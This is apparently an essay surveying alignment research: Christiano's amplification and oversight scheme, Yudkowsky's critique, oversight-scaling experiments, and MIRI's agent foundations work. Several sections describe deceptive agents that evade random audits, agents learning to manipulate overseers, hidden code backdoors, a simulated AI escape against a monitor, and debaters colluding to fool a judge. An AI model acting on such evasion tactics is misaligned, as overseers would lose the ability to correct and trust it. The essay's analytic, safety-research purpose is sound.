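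Christiano's main protection during distillation is informed oversight, which means the overseer knows enough about why an agent acted to judge whether the action was good. Training therefore rewards the agent both for its work and for answering detailed questions about its reasoning. The overseer is the whole amplified group, H working with many copies of Aₙ. The new agent, Aₙ₊₁, should be stronger than Aₙ but much weaker than this group, so the group should be able to follow its reasoning.

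Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the group makes them at random and punishes subversion severely. If it checks 1% of actions, the penalty for cheating has to be more than 99 times the gain, assuming that every check catches the cheat. According to the FAQ, nothing guarantees that an agent's explanations match its reasoning, and getting AI to describe its reasoning in terms people can understand is a major open problem. Random checks would not deter the patient deceiver that Hubinger and colleagues described if it can tell when the checks have ended.

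Adversarial training addresses some of what oversight misses. When a red team finds a situation in which the agent would act against its operators, the agent trains on it before deployment. Christiano also hoped to find proofs that an agent would not misbehave, or to understand its internals well enough to see why it wouldn't. In his 2022 discussion with Alfour, he proposed better AI overseers to fix poor evaluations of a model's work, though better overseers do not by themselves prevent deceptive alignment.

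The remaining two protections concern amplification. Reliability amplification combines agents that usually answer correctly into a group that almost always does. Security amplification reduces the number of inputs that can make the whole group behave unpredictably or work against its operators. An example of such an input is a strange but compelling argument that every member would accept.

Even with these protections, an instruction that passes through a hundred layers of assistants could become badly distorted. Christiano therefore wanted each round to preserve corrigibility, which he took to include being very careful about whether one is really helping. A corrigible assistant that is unsure what its overseer wants asks before it acts. He thought that corrigibility has a simple core and that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more corrigible, which would let small errors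 shrink from round to round. He accepted that either belief could be false, which would make him far more pessimistic about the whole approach. Dai suggested that corrigibility might only seem simple, and that it might be as hard to learn as human values.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* challenges the induction itself, arguing that an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain options. A spam filter may serve its users well as long as it can't send messages, but this is no evidence that it would behave well if it could. Suppose Aₙ is aligned on tasks Tₙ with options Pₙ. Christiano needs Aₙ₊₁ to be aligned on the harder tasks Tₙ₊₁ with the wider options Pₙ₊₁, and showing that it still behaves well on the old tasks does not establish this.

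The same essay describes how H's ordinary habits could produce a manipulative agent. If she asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan she likes, distillation favours agents that win her approval quickly. After a few more rounds, they may become very good at manipulating her, and she would have to rely on these same agents to detect the manipulation.

Christiano had already answered a version of the first objection. He defined an aligned agent as one that tries its best to do what people want, which he said makes sense at any level of ability. If such an agent chose a goal for its successor that was plainly against human interests, it would already have stopped trying. He agreed that an agent might still generalise catastrophically to new situations, but regarded that as a general problem of making machine learning reliable. The concept of preserving alignment therefore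 still makes sense under his definition, but red teams and security amplification have to make sure that agents keep trying in new situations.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the group splits a task into 1,000 calls to an agent, each call has an independent 0.001 chance of a harmful error, and any one error spoils the result. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the system usually fails even though each call is right 99.9% of the time.

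Now suppose that three copies make each call and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong majority is 3(0.001)²(0.999) + (0.001)³, or about three in a million. Over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 0.3%. Voting makes the system about 200 times less likely to fail and takes three times as much computation.

But copies of one trained model have the same weights, so they will tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. If a tenth of the errors affect all three copies, the system fails about 10% of the time. If all the errors do, the failure rate remains 63% even with voting. Sampling different answers from the model would not help much if its training had left it with a false belief or a bad goal.

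Voting can even make failure more likely. One commenter noted that Christiano's scheme seemed to assume a small chance of failure on every input. If an agent gets a particular question wrong 80% of the time, a majority of three independent copies will be wrong about 90% of the time. Reliability amplification therefore depends on security amplification, which is supposed to make such inputs rare.

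Christiano knew that simple voting was not enough, because open-ended questions have many good answers and three aligned agents may propose three different plans. In his 2016 scheme, three agents discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two aligned agents can always recognise a good answer and outvote one bad agent, a failure rate of ε falls to roughly a constant times ε². Voting doesn't help if they can't tell good answers from bad ones. He also required the agents to have similar abilities, since a much cleverer bad agent could steer the other two towards whichever of their proposals had a flaw they couldn't see.

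Discussion also uses time that the agents could have spent on the task, so reliability has a price in capability. Suppose that amplification adds an amount Δ′ of capability and multiplies the failure rate by *R*′, while voting costs an amount Δ of capability and divides the failure rate by *R*. Christiano wanted a procedure for which

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

For example, if amplification makes failures 1,000 times more common and each round of voting makes them ten times rarer, it takes three rounds of voting to bring the failure rate back to where it was before one round of amplification. The agents become more capable overall only if amplification adds more capability than the three rounds of voting remove. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that such a procedure exists. He wrote that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification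 did not work well.

### Adding search

Christiano used AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a model for combining learning with search. Its neural network identified promising moves, and a search used them to look ahead and find better ones. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search selected, which made the next search stronger. The search corresponded to amplification and the training to distillation.

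In Go, the search has a definite goal, which is to win. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano wrote that using the same kind of search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He suggested replacing it with another way of improving an agent's decisions, such as letting it think for longer. An agent that already wants to be aligned might then become smarter and better aligned.

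This suggests how ALBA could use search safely. A search program could propose many plans, and the amplified group could judge them by its own understanding of what H wants. As with the closed tunnel, the danger is that the search will find plans the group overrates. If the group badly overrates one plan in 10,000, a search through 100,000 plans will find about ten such plans, and one of them may well get the top score. The group therefore needs to be hard to fool even when something is searching for its weaknesses, and security amplification is supposed to make it so.

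ALBA needs the same protection even without search, because training an agent to get high ratings also pushes it to find its overseer's mistakes. This is the best reason in Christiano's writing to think that search would be easier to add once learning was safe. His argument reduced the number of unsolved problems, but the most important one remained because no one had a working method of security amplification. He also chose to work on reinforcement learning and AlphaGo-style systems partly because he thought they were especially hard to align, so methods that worked for them would probably work elsewhere.

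### Yudkowsky's challenges

On 19 May 2018, MIRI (2018) published a critique of ALBA that Yudkowsky wrote in March, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky was interested in the proposal but could not find a version in which every part worked at once.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the whole room answers questions in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the man can't make it order food he likes, because he doesn't understand the order. Yudkowsky feared that ALBA would produce a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" in which each agent handles a small piece of a plan and none understands the whole, so their good intentions would have no effect on consequences that none of them could see.

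Christiano replied that he was not relying on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such optimisation, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could carry out a misaligned process. Amplification would work only if people could avoid this while still making the group more capable.

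Yudkowsky also doubted that the group would become capable enough. Christiano had told him that each simulated person might work for only a day, because collecting enough examples of people working for a month would be too expensive. Yudkowsky imagined agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their day. He asked how any number of them, each starting afresh, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires some calculus to understand. They could do it by blindly executing a program for a more intelligent AI, but then that program would have to be aligned, which is the original problem.

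Part of the difficulty is that people cannot write down everything they learn. A commenter under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* made this point about a version of Christiano's scheme. After a month of studying calculus, a student has intuitions about which approach to try, and not all of them are in her notes. If a new agent starts every morning with only the notes, these agents together may never get as far as one person who kept studying.

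Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a human think for as long as she liked, but he thought that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He proposed settling the question about Hessian-free optimisation by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he wanted simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He said he didn't understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to know which tasks those would be.

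They also disagreed about distillation. Yudkowsky liked the idea of exactly imitating a trustworthy human, because the copy would be as trustworthy as the original. Training by reward doesn't guarantee this. If people ask for a program that solves Rubik's Cube puzzles, they can easily check that it solves them. It is much harder to check that it wasn't also designed to do something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals.

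He thought that exact imitation would require an AI far more capable than the person it copied, just as a person imitating a pocket calculator needs all of the calculator's abilities on top of her own. In that case, someone would have to align a superintelligence before the scheme could start. If the imitation were inexact, the guarantee might disappear. A copy that behaved like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be safe, but one that merely seemed human to a human judge could be hiding almost anything.

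Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He expected his agents to be imperfect copies that "mess up all over the place". He wanted informed oversight and adversarial training to ensure that their failures came from incompetence, never from harmful optimisation. He said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible.

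The exchange stalled here. Yudkowsky had asked what assumption, narrower than "aligned parts make an aligned whole", would make amplification safe. Christiano proposed the absence of problematic optimisation, but he had no test for such optimisation and no procedure known to avoid it. Yudkowsky had no proof that such a procedure was impossible. He concluded that ALBA would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real, but could not see why Yudkowsky thought overcoming them would be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. They did not agree on an experiment. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

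### Experiments on amplification and oversight

Later that year, Christiano and colleagues ran the first experiments on amplification, using five small computational tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to predict where an item will be after up to 63 moves. To find an item's position after 12 moves, the system can first find its position after six, then find where another six moves lead from there. Training gave the model the correct result of a single move and a method for breaking longer questions into shorter ones, but never the right answer to the full question.

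A hand-written program, rather than a person, broke up the questions. A second model learned to imitate the program, so the experimenters had to run the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, but was at worst modestly slower to learn the tasks. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations.

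Errors passed from one level to the next. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model alone was on questions one level simpler, because it needed several of those simpler answers to be right. The model was less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. Training still succeeded, helped by a rule that returned a question mark when the answers to simpler questions conflicted. This is encouraging evidence that the basic loop is stable, at least where the system can detect many of its own mistakes.

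The experiment provides very little evidence about Yudkowsky's challenges. The tasks had known solutions, which the experimenters, as OpenAI put it, pretended not to know, and a programmer had already worked out how to divide the tasks. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results did not show whether humans can divide up interesting real-world problems. The tasks also gave the model no way to gain by deceiving its overseer.

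Debate is a related way to help a weak overseer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each smaller question, whereas in debate the answers come from opponents who are each trying to win. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it when the other side points it out.

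*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well overseers cope with stronger opponents in debate and three other games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

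They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. They then compared these ratings with a general rating of each model's ability. In debate, judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed flat. In Mafia, both sides did better as their general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

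Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate how often people could successfully oversee a much more capable system through a chain of overseers, each of which, once trusted, oversees a stronger one. Christiano describes a similar chain in his reply to the evolution analogy. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Larger gaps gave lower rates.

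Some invented figures show why adding more steps is not a general solution. If the opponent's rating in a game is *H* and the overseer's is *G*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of ability at the game, and that the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Overseeing an AI 400 points stronger in a single step then works half the time. With one intermediate overseer, each of the two steps works 76% of the time, so both work 58% of the time. With four steps, each works 85% of the time, but all four work only 52% of the time. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, a single step works 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Smaller steps therefore help only when catching misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it, and even then, adding too many steps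 lowers the chance that they all work.

These rates give an idea of what happens if amplification fails to make the overseer stronger than the agent it trains. They are not estimates of ALBA's chance of success, because Christiano intended the overseer to be an amplified group with that advantage, whereas in three of the games the overseer faces a stronger opponent without amplification. The calculation also treats a single defeat as the failure of the whole chain, which is right for a deceptive AI that becomes the next trusted overseer, but too strict for a mistake that people can notice and correct.

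The games are also limited. The models were role-playing an escaping AI rather than trying to escape, and the hidden faults in the code were often obvious to humans. The debate result comes from questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. On another question set, BoolQ, judges barely improved with general ability. The experiments also relied on the assumption that the debaters would really oppose each other. Two advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and two copies of the same trained model may share a reason to do so.

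Chen and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 avoided some of these limits because the overseer was doing real training, but it relied on an audit that people had designed. ALBA's later rounds are for work that no person can score, where the only check on a new agent is the judgement of earlier agents.

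## MIRI's approach: understanding reasoning before building it

MIRI wanted a reason to trust a powerful AI that did not depend on the judgement of earlier AIs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that even extensive testing could not provide such a reason by itself. Their example was a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this design in a simulation containing only the parts of the board that seemed relevant.

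Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, and his colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted a formal account of what problem a safe AI has to solve and why a particular AI solves it. They thought researchers could already work on stating the problem, even though nobody can explain why a particular AI works before it exists.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as a model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the last, whereas no chess position forces the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that traces every possible sequence of moves and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree of moves, but without this idea it would be hard to explain why any practical chess program plays well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description of intelligence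 in general.

### Four problems about ideal agents

MIRI called the core of this work highly reliable agent design (HRAD). One of its four problems was how an agent should model a world that contains it. The standard idealised account of learning from observation is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, but it defines good prediction for an observer outside the world. Suppose an AI predicts the temperature of a server room while running on one of the servers. The longer it calculates, the warmer the room gets, so its hypotheses about the room have to include the AI itself. Solomonoff induction does not specify which hypotheses those are, or which of them count as simple.

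Goals raise a similar difficulty. An AI meant to make diamonds might define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms, then find that its best model of physics contains nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom.

Decision theory was another of the problems. An agent chooses by comparing what would happen if it took each available action. But if the agent is a program whose code determines what it will do, it will take only one of those actions, and it needs some way to work out what the others would have led to. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of a program. Suppose each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gains it a point whatever the other does. If both reason this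 way, each gets 1 point. But they run the same code and must make the same choice, so each would have got 2 by cooperating.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time. If the 98% holds whichever choice the program makes, cooperating earns 1.96 points on average and defecting earns 1.04. A satisfactory theory would have to explain when a program may assume that the percentage doesn't depend on its choice. Soares and Fallenstein thought the question mattered in practice because other people and machines will act on predictions of what an advanced AI will do.

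MIRI also wanted to know how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, a problem it called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Engineers can already verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But nobody can list in advance everything that an artificial commander running a whole war will do. If its designer could, the commander would be no smarter than the designer. The designer therefore has to show that the commander reasons well without knowing what it will conclude.

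Formal logic makes this difficult. Suppose an AI takes only actions that it can prove are safe, and its successor uses the same rules of proof. To approve the successor, the AI would try to prove that everything provable by those rules is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about its own rules. The AI can approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

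The remaining problem was logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who has the full plans but no time to work through them might reasonably consider both chutes equally likely. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what she knows.

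Logical uncertainty affects the other problems too. An AI has to form beliefs about computations it cannot carry out in full when it models a room that contains it, guesses what its copy will do, or decides whether to trust a smarter successor.

### What it means to give a digit of pi a probability

The digits of pi are a cleaner example. The definition of pi already settles whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is a 7. But nobody has calculated that digit, and a sensible person would accept nine-to-one odds when betting that it is a 7.

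Under standard probability theory, someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic cannot make this bet. If a statement A implies a statement B, B must be at least as probable as A, since B is true whenever A is. The axioms imply the correct statement about the digit, so someone who gives the axioms a probability of 1 must also give the correct statement a probability of 1 and the nine wrong ones 0. She can do this only by calculating the digit first.

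A probability of 10% must therefore describe the reasoner's own state of knowledge. It can be read as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A long series of such prices is easier to check than a single one. If she prices tickets on 1,000 distant digits at 10 cents each, about 100 of the tickets should pay out.

The prices should also be consistent with each other. She knows that exactly one of the ten possible digits is correct, so the ten tickets for one place should cost $1 in total, even if she has no idea which one will pay. If she discovers a shortcut that reveals something about certain digits, the prices of their tickets should change before anyone finishes the full calculation.

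In 2014 nobody knew how to meet all these demands. Soares and Fallenstein reported that theorists had defined one attractive way to assign initial probabilities to logical statements, but others had then shown that no program could even approximate it. Christiano had proposed another, which Soares and Fallenstein did not consider fully satisfactory either.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, found a single criterion that covers most of these demands. He published it with Soares, Taylor and two others as *Logical Induction*. The criterion is based on an imaginary market in tickets like the ones for pi, with a ticket for every statement in a formal language. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each ticket, and these prices are its probabilities. Meanwhile, a separate program proves one theorem after another.

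Traders watch the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader can be any program that runs reasonably fast, which here means that the time it takes on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders also have to change gradually as prices change.

Many tickets take a very long time to pay, and some never do, so the criterion values a trader's unsettled tickets under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible net values of its position, over all days and all of these assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader never risks more than some fixed sum, and its possible winnings grow without limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit its prices.

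Suppose the ten tickets for one distant digit cost 90 cents in total. Once the program has proved that exactly one of them pays $1, a trader can buy all ten and be sure of making 10 cents without knowing anything about the digit. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with other digits, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so the criterion requires the reasoner to eventually stop making it.

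The same kind of argument brings the price of each ticket close to 10 cents. Suppose the reasoner asks 15 cents for "the digit is a 7" at one distant place after another. A trader that sells 1,000 of these tickets takes in $150. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, it pays out about $100 and keeps about $50. It has to limit how many unsettled tickets it has at once, because each could lose it 85 cents, but it can sell more as the old ones settle. If the price dropped to 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. At 10 cents, a trader can profit only by finding a pattern that predicts the digits better than chance. The prices must come to reflect any such pattern that a fast program can find, and otherwise stay close to 10 cents. As far as anyone knows, the digits of pi have no such pattern.

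Garrabrant and his colleagues wrote a program that satisfies this criterion. Each day it combines the orders of a growing list of traders, holding each to a budget and giving less weight to traders further down the list. On day *n*, it looks for prices at which the combined orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the orders change gradually with the prices. The combined orders can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. If any one trader could gain without limit, the combined orders would too, so no trader can.

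Other useful properties follow from the criterion. The price of each statement converges to a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can produce an endless list of provable statements, the reasoner learns to give them high prices as they appear, often long before anyone could work through the proofs. The reasoner also comes to trust its own future prices, which is relevant to the problem of trusting a successor. Soares considered logical induction serious progress on two, and perhaps three, of MIRI's big open problems.

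But the criterion applies only in the long run. A reasoner could announce absurd prices for a million days and still satisfy it, so long as it improved afterwards. Garrabrant's program is also far too slow to use in practice, and good prices do not provide a goal or a way to choose actions. The program finds good prices by giving influence to traders that have done well. This is a kind of learning, and it may bring back some of the dangers of learning.

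### Soares's case for basic theory

Dewey thought HRAD was unlikely to help much, partly because he had found no case of anyone using a complete theoretical description of an AI system to explain or fix the system's faults. Soares replied in 2017 in the comments on Dewey's assessment.

Soares was worried about early design decisions that look minor but are very hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A C program that copies text therefore keeps copying until it reaches that character. If the text is too long for the space set aside for it, a careless program will overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which attackers can exploit. Soares pointed out that this decision was still a major source of security holes decades later. He expected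 AI developers to face similar decisions, some of which could make a system "extremely difficult to align".

Soares did not think the software had to be free of bugs or come with a proof of safety. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it could not build general AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time. Dewey had understood the case for HRAD to be mainly about unforeseen problems, but Soares gave these less emphasis.

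Dewey found this confusing, because Soares also said that MIRI had not chosen to study logical uncertainty with a particular failure in mind. Soares explained that MIRI expected several kinds of failure. For example, an AI's goal might match the intended one only until the AI became more capable, or an AI might deceive its programmers because their false beliefs helped it achieve its goal. No single HRAD problem corresponds to any one of these failures. But Soares thought that understanding how an AI reasons about the consequences of its actions would make many of them easier to deal with, including some that nobody had thought of.

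One of Dewey's two main examples was AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. Soares said AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought better examples of useful basic theory came from the work of Bayes, Turing, Shannon and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. Researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify methods in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

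This is a reasonable defence of basic theory, but it does not answer Dewey's doubt about whether HRAD would describe the AI people actually build. Dewey pointed out that even if someone showed that a neural network trained to predict its inputs approximates Solomonoff induction, that description might not help anyone understand how the network could fail.

A commenter suggested that HRAD might play a more modest role, providing precise requirements for one part of an AI, much as temporal logic does for programs that share data. Such programs can corrupt the data or end up waiting for one another forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state exactly what should happen, such as that a program which asks for access will eventually get it. This makes the sharing much easier to get right, though it doesn't help them design the user interface or save memory.

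*2018 update* (Soares, 2018) described the purpose of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, Soares recalled that at ten he could not understand how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he understood it, because later mathematicians had developed better concepts that he could learn. He suspected that today's concepts of optimising for something, or of aiming an AI at a task, were still too confused for the precision that alignment requires. He hoped that solutions to MIRI's problems would let future developers see the problem clearly, which could be useful whether or not they relied on learning, but he did not expect the solutions to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AI.

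### Whether the caricature is fair

Someone who distrusts learning, as MIRI does in Christiano's caricature, can replace it, restrict it or try to understand it. The parcel company whose model estimated that a closed tunnel took four seconds to cross could replace the model with driving times calculated from maps and speed limits. It could restrict the model by having hand-written code reject any driving time that implies an impossible speed. Or it could leave the model in its present role and find out what went wrong inside it. MIRI's researchers tried or considered all three approaches.

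The caricature is most accurate about the wish to replace learning. In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that "our current methods of alignment do not scale". He thought that getting a general AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe would be at least 90% of the work of alignment. He therefore thought that the main difficulty was getting a trained AI to pursue any chosen goal, however modest, and that choosing a good one was a small part of the problem.

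Soares also wrote in 2018 that even after great progress in making current systems more robust, a general AI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice". By then, MIRI had begun looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Christiano had described MIRI's traditional goal similarly in 2017. As he understood it, MIRI wanted to break thinking into steps explicit enough to program, such as making one logical deduction or adjusting the probability of one hypothesis.

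In 2018 Christiano argued that agent foundations could address the central difficulties, rather than defer them, mainly if researchers planned to give up large-scale machine learning altogether. A commenter explaining MIRI's views replied that Soares thought aligned general AI, if anyone managed to build it, would most likely combine ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks with very different methods. The commenter would not have called this giving up large-scale machine learning, though he thought Christiano might. He thought the more important disagreement was about how hard it would be to solve the problem with the machine learning of 2018.

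Whether Soares's mixture counts as giving up learning depends on what the learned parts do. A learned component that only recognises objects in camera images has little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, but if a learned component makes the plans, its designers face the problem Christiano was working on. According to Taylor, MIRI's view allowed "messy" components only if their abilities were severely restricted. Such a design would use learning but keep it away from the tasks where a wrong goal does the most damage, which is close to what Christiano meant by routing around learning.

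The 2016 agenda on aligning machine-learning systems is the best evidence against the caricature. MIRI announced that half of its team would work on it. According to a comment in *MIRI update and fundraising case*, the agenda was for a pessimistic scenario in which general AI might arrive soon and the technology is not much more principled than deep learning. Taylor's talk from the same year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, also started from the possibility that general AI will have a lot in common with current machine learning.

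Some of the agenda's problems would have fitted easily into Christiano's programme. One was how to get a system to notice when its training examples don't settle how to treat a new case. An agent that had learned to reach red doors, for example, would ideally stop at a blue one and ask what its operators wanted. Another was how to make an AI pursue a result in the outside world instead of a good reading on its own sensors.

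The caricature is therefore roughly right about what Soares and Yudkowsky expected from learning as practised in 2017. But they did not want to avoid learning entirely, and MIRI did some work on aligning learned systems. The caricature also overlooks that a theory of good reasoning could help someone studying a trained network know what to look for.

### From machine learning back to new foundations

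MIRI soon cut back its machine-learning agenda, although it was becoming more confident that general AI would come from machine learning. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI gave a moderately higher probability than before to general AI arriving before 2035, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI also gave more weight to scenarios in which general AI shares features with existing machine-learning systems.

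According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the institute reduced its focus on the agenda because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. MIRI still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but the researchers who had been working on them had moved to other projects.

Taylor, who had led the agenda, said she had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong sense of how to solve them. Researchers had a clear idea of what a good solution to logical uncertainty would look like, but she was not sure that any recognisable mathematical statement captured the problem of pursuing results in the outside world. She also spent most of her time on other things, including logical induction. She came to believe that essential problems of AI safety were philosophically hard, and that attempts to formalise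 current thinking about them would fail because that thinking was confused. Trying to align learning systems directly had thus led her towards something like Soares's argument for deconfusion.

MIRI's assessments of its own progress show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), it gave its 2016 work on logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (the problem of predicting a world that contains the predictor) a 5, Vingean reflection a 4, decision theory a 3, specifying human values a 2, and making AI tolerant of its designers' mistakes, which includes corrigibility, a 1. MIRI classified most of its machine-learning agenda under the last two headings. Although these are self-assessments, they suggest that MIRI made the most progress on problems with a clear mathematical form, which were not necessarily the problems whose solution would make a real AI safer.

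In 2017 Garrabrant reorganised agent foundations around embedded agency, the idea that an agent is part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, logical uncertainty became part of the problem of modelling the world. Garrabrant also added a category, subsystem alignment, for the problem of parts of an agent working against the whole. MIRI had turned to this problem after discussions that included essays by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Taylor. Agent foundations researchers were therefore studying a problem related to inner misalignment before Hubinger and colleagues published their account in 2019.

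MIRI's largest effort from 2017 to 2020, however, was a search for new foundations for optimisation. Researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a language suited to abstract mathematical reasoning. Soares did not claim that the results would compete with modern machine learning, and conceded that they would not sort pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI kept the technical details secret, partly to avoid hastening general AI. Soares wrote that nobody working on the research expected it to end soon.

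Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. He did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too difficult, or the theory was flawed. Because MIRI had kept the details secret, outsiders could not easily tell either.

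This was the most direct attempt by either programme to do without gradient descent, so its failure is evidence that learning can't be replaced in the time available. But it was one attempt by a small institute over about three years, and Soares and others still had some hope for the underlying theory. The failure did not make MIRI's leaders more optimistic about anyone else's approach.

However, MIRI continued to support agent foundations. It considered two projects the most interesting of its public work that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy, with Alex Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for an agent whose hypotheses may all be wrong. The agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case they allow.

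In the year that MIRI gave up its main effort to replace learning, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher there, was helping to develop Christiano's alternative. He compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and argued that one form of amplification is outer aligned.

### The turn to policy

For several years after 2020, MIRI looked for a new direction without settling on one. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), who had recently become chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore made policy and communication its main work. ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss the danger, and MIRI now thought that governments might act to stop the development of AI smarter than humans. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general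 audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The change of strategy also changed the role of agent foundations in MIRI's plans. In 2018, Soares hoped that MIRI could resolve enough confusion before general AI arrived and then pass the understanding on to whoever needed it. By 2024, MIRI no longer expected any alignment research to be ready in time, so progress on the theory would depend first on governments slowing AI down.

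MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute in 2024, and small groups and independent researchers, including Kosoy, have since carried on most of the work. MIRI's 2020 report quotes her description of infra-Bayesianism as "opening the way towards applying learning theory to many problems" that had seemed incompatible with it. In her branch of agent foundations, researchers study what an ideal learner could guarantee in a world too complicated for it to model exactly.

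## Whether the dangers of learning return in idealised reasoning

An ideal learner may share the faults that made MIRI distrust machine learning, because it still learns. Christiano argued this in July 2017, in the comments on Dewey's assessment of HRAD. Dai had complained that few people had criticised Christiano's approach in public, and Christiano agreed that more of its problems would turn up. But he said he was already writing pseudocode that people could criticise, while parts of MIRI's approach were still too vague for that. He expected many of his problems to appear in MIRI's approach too.

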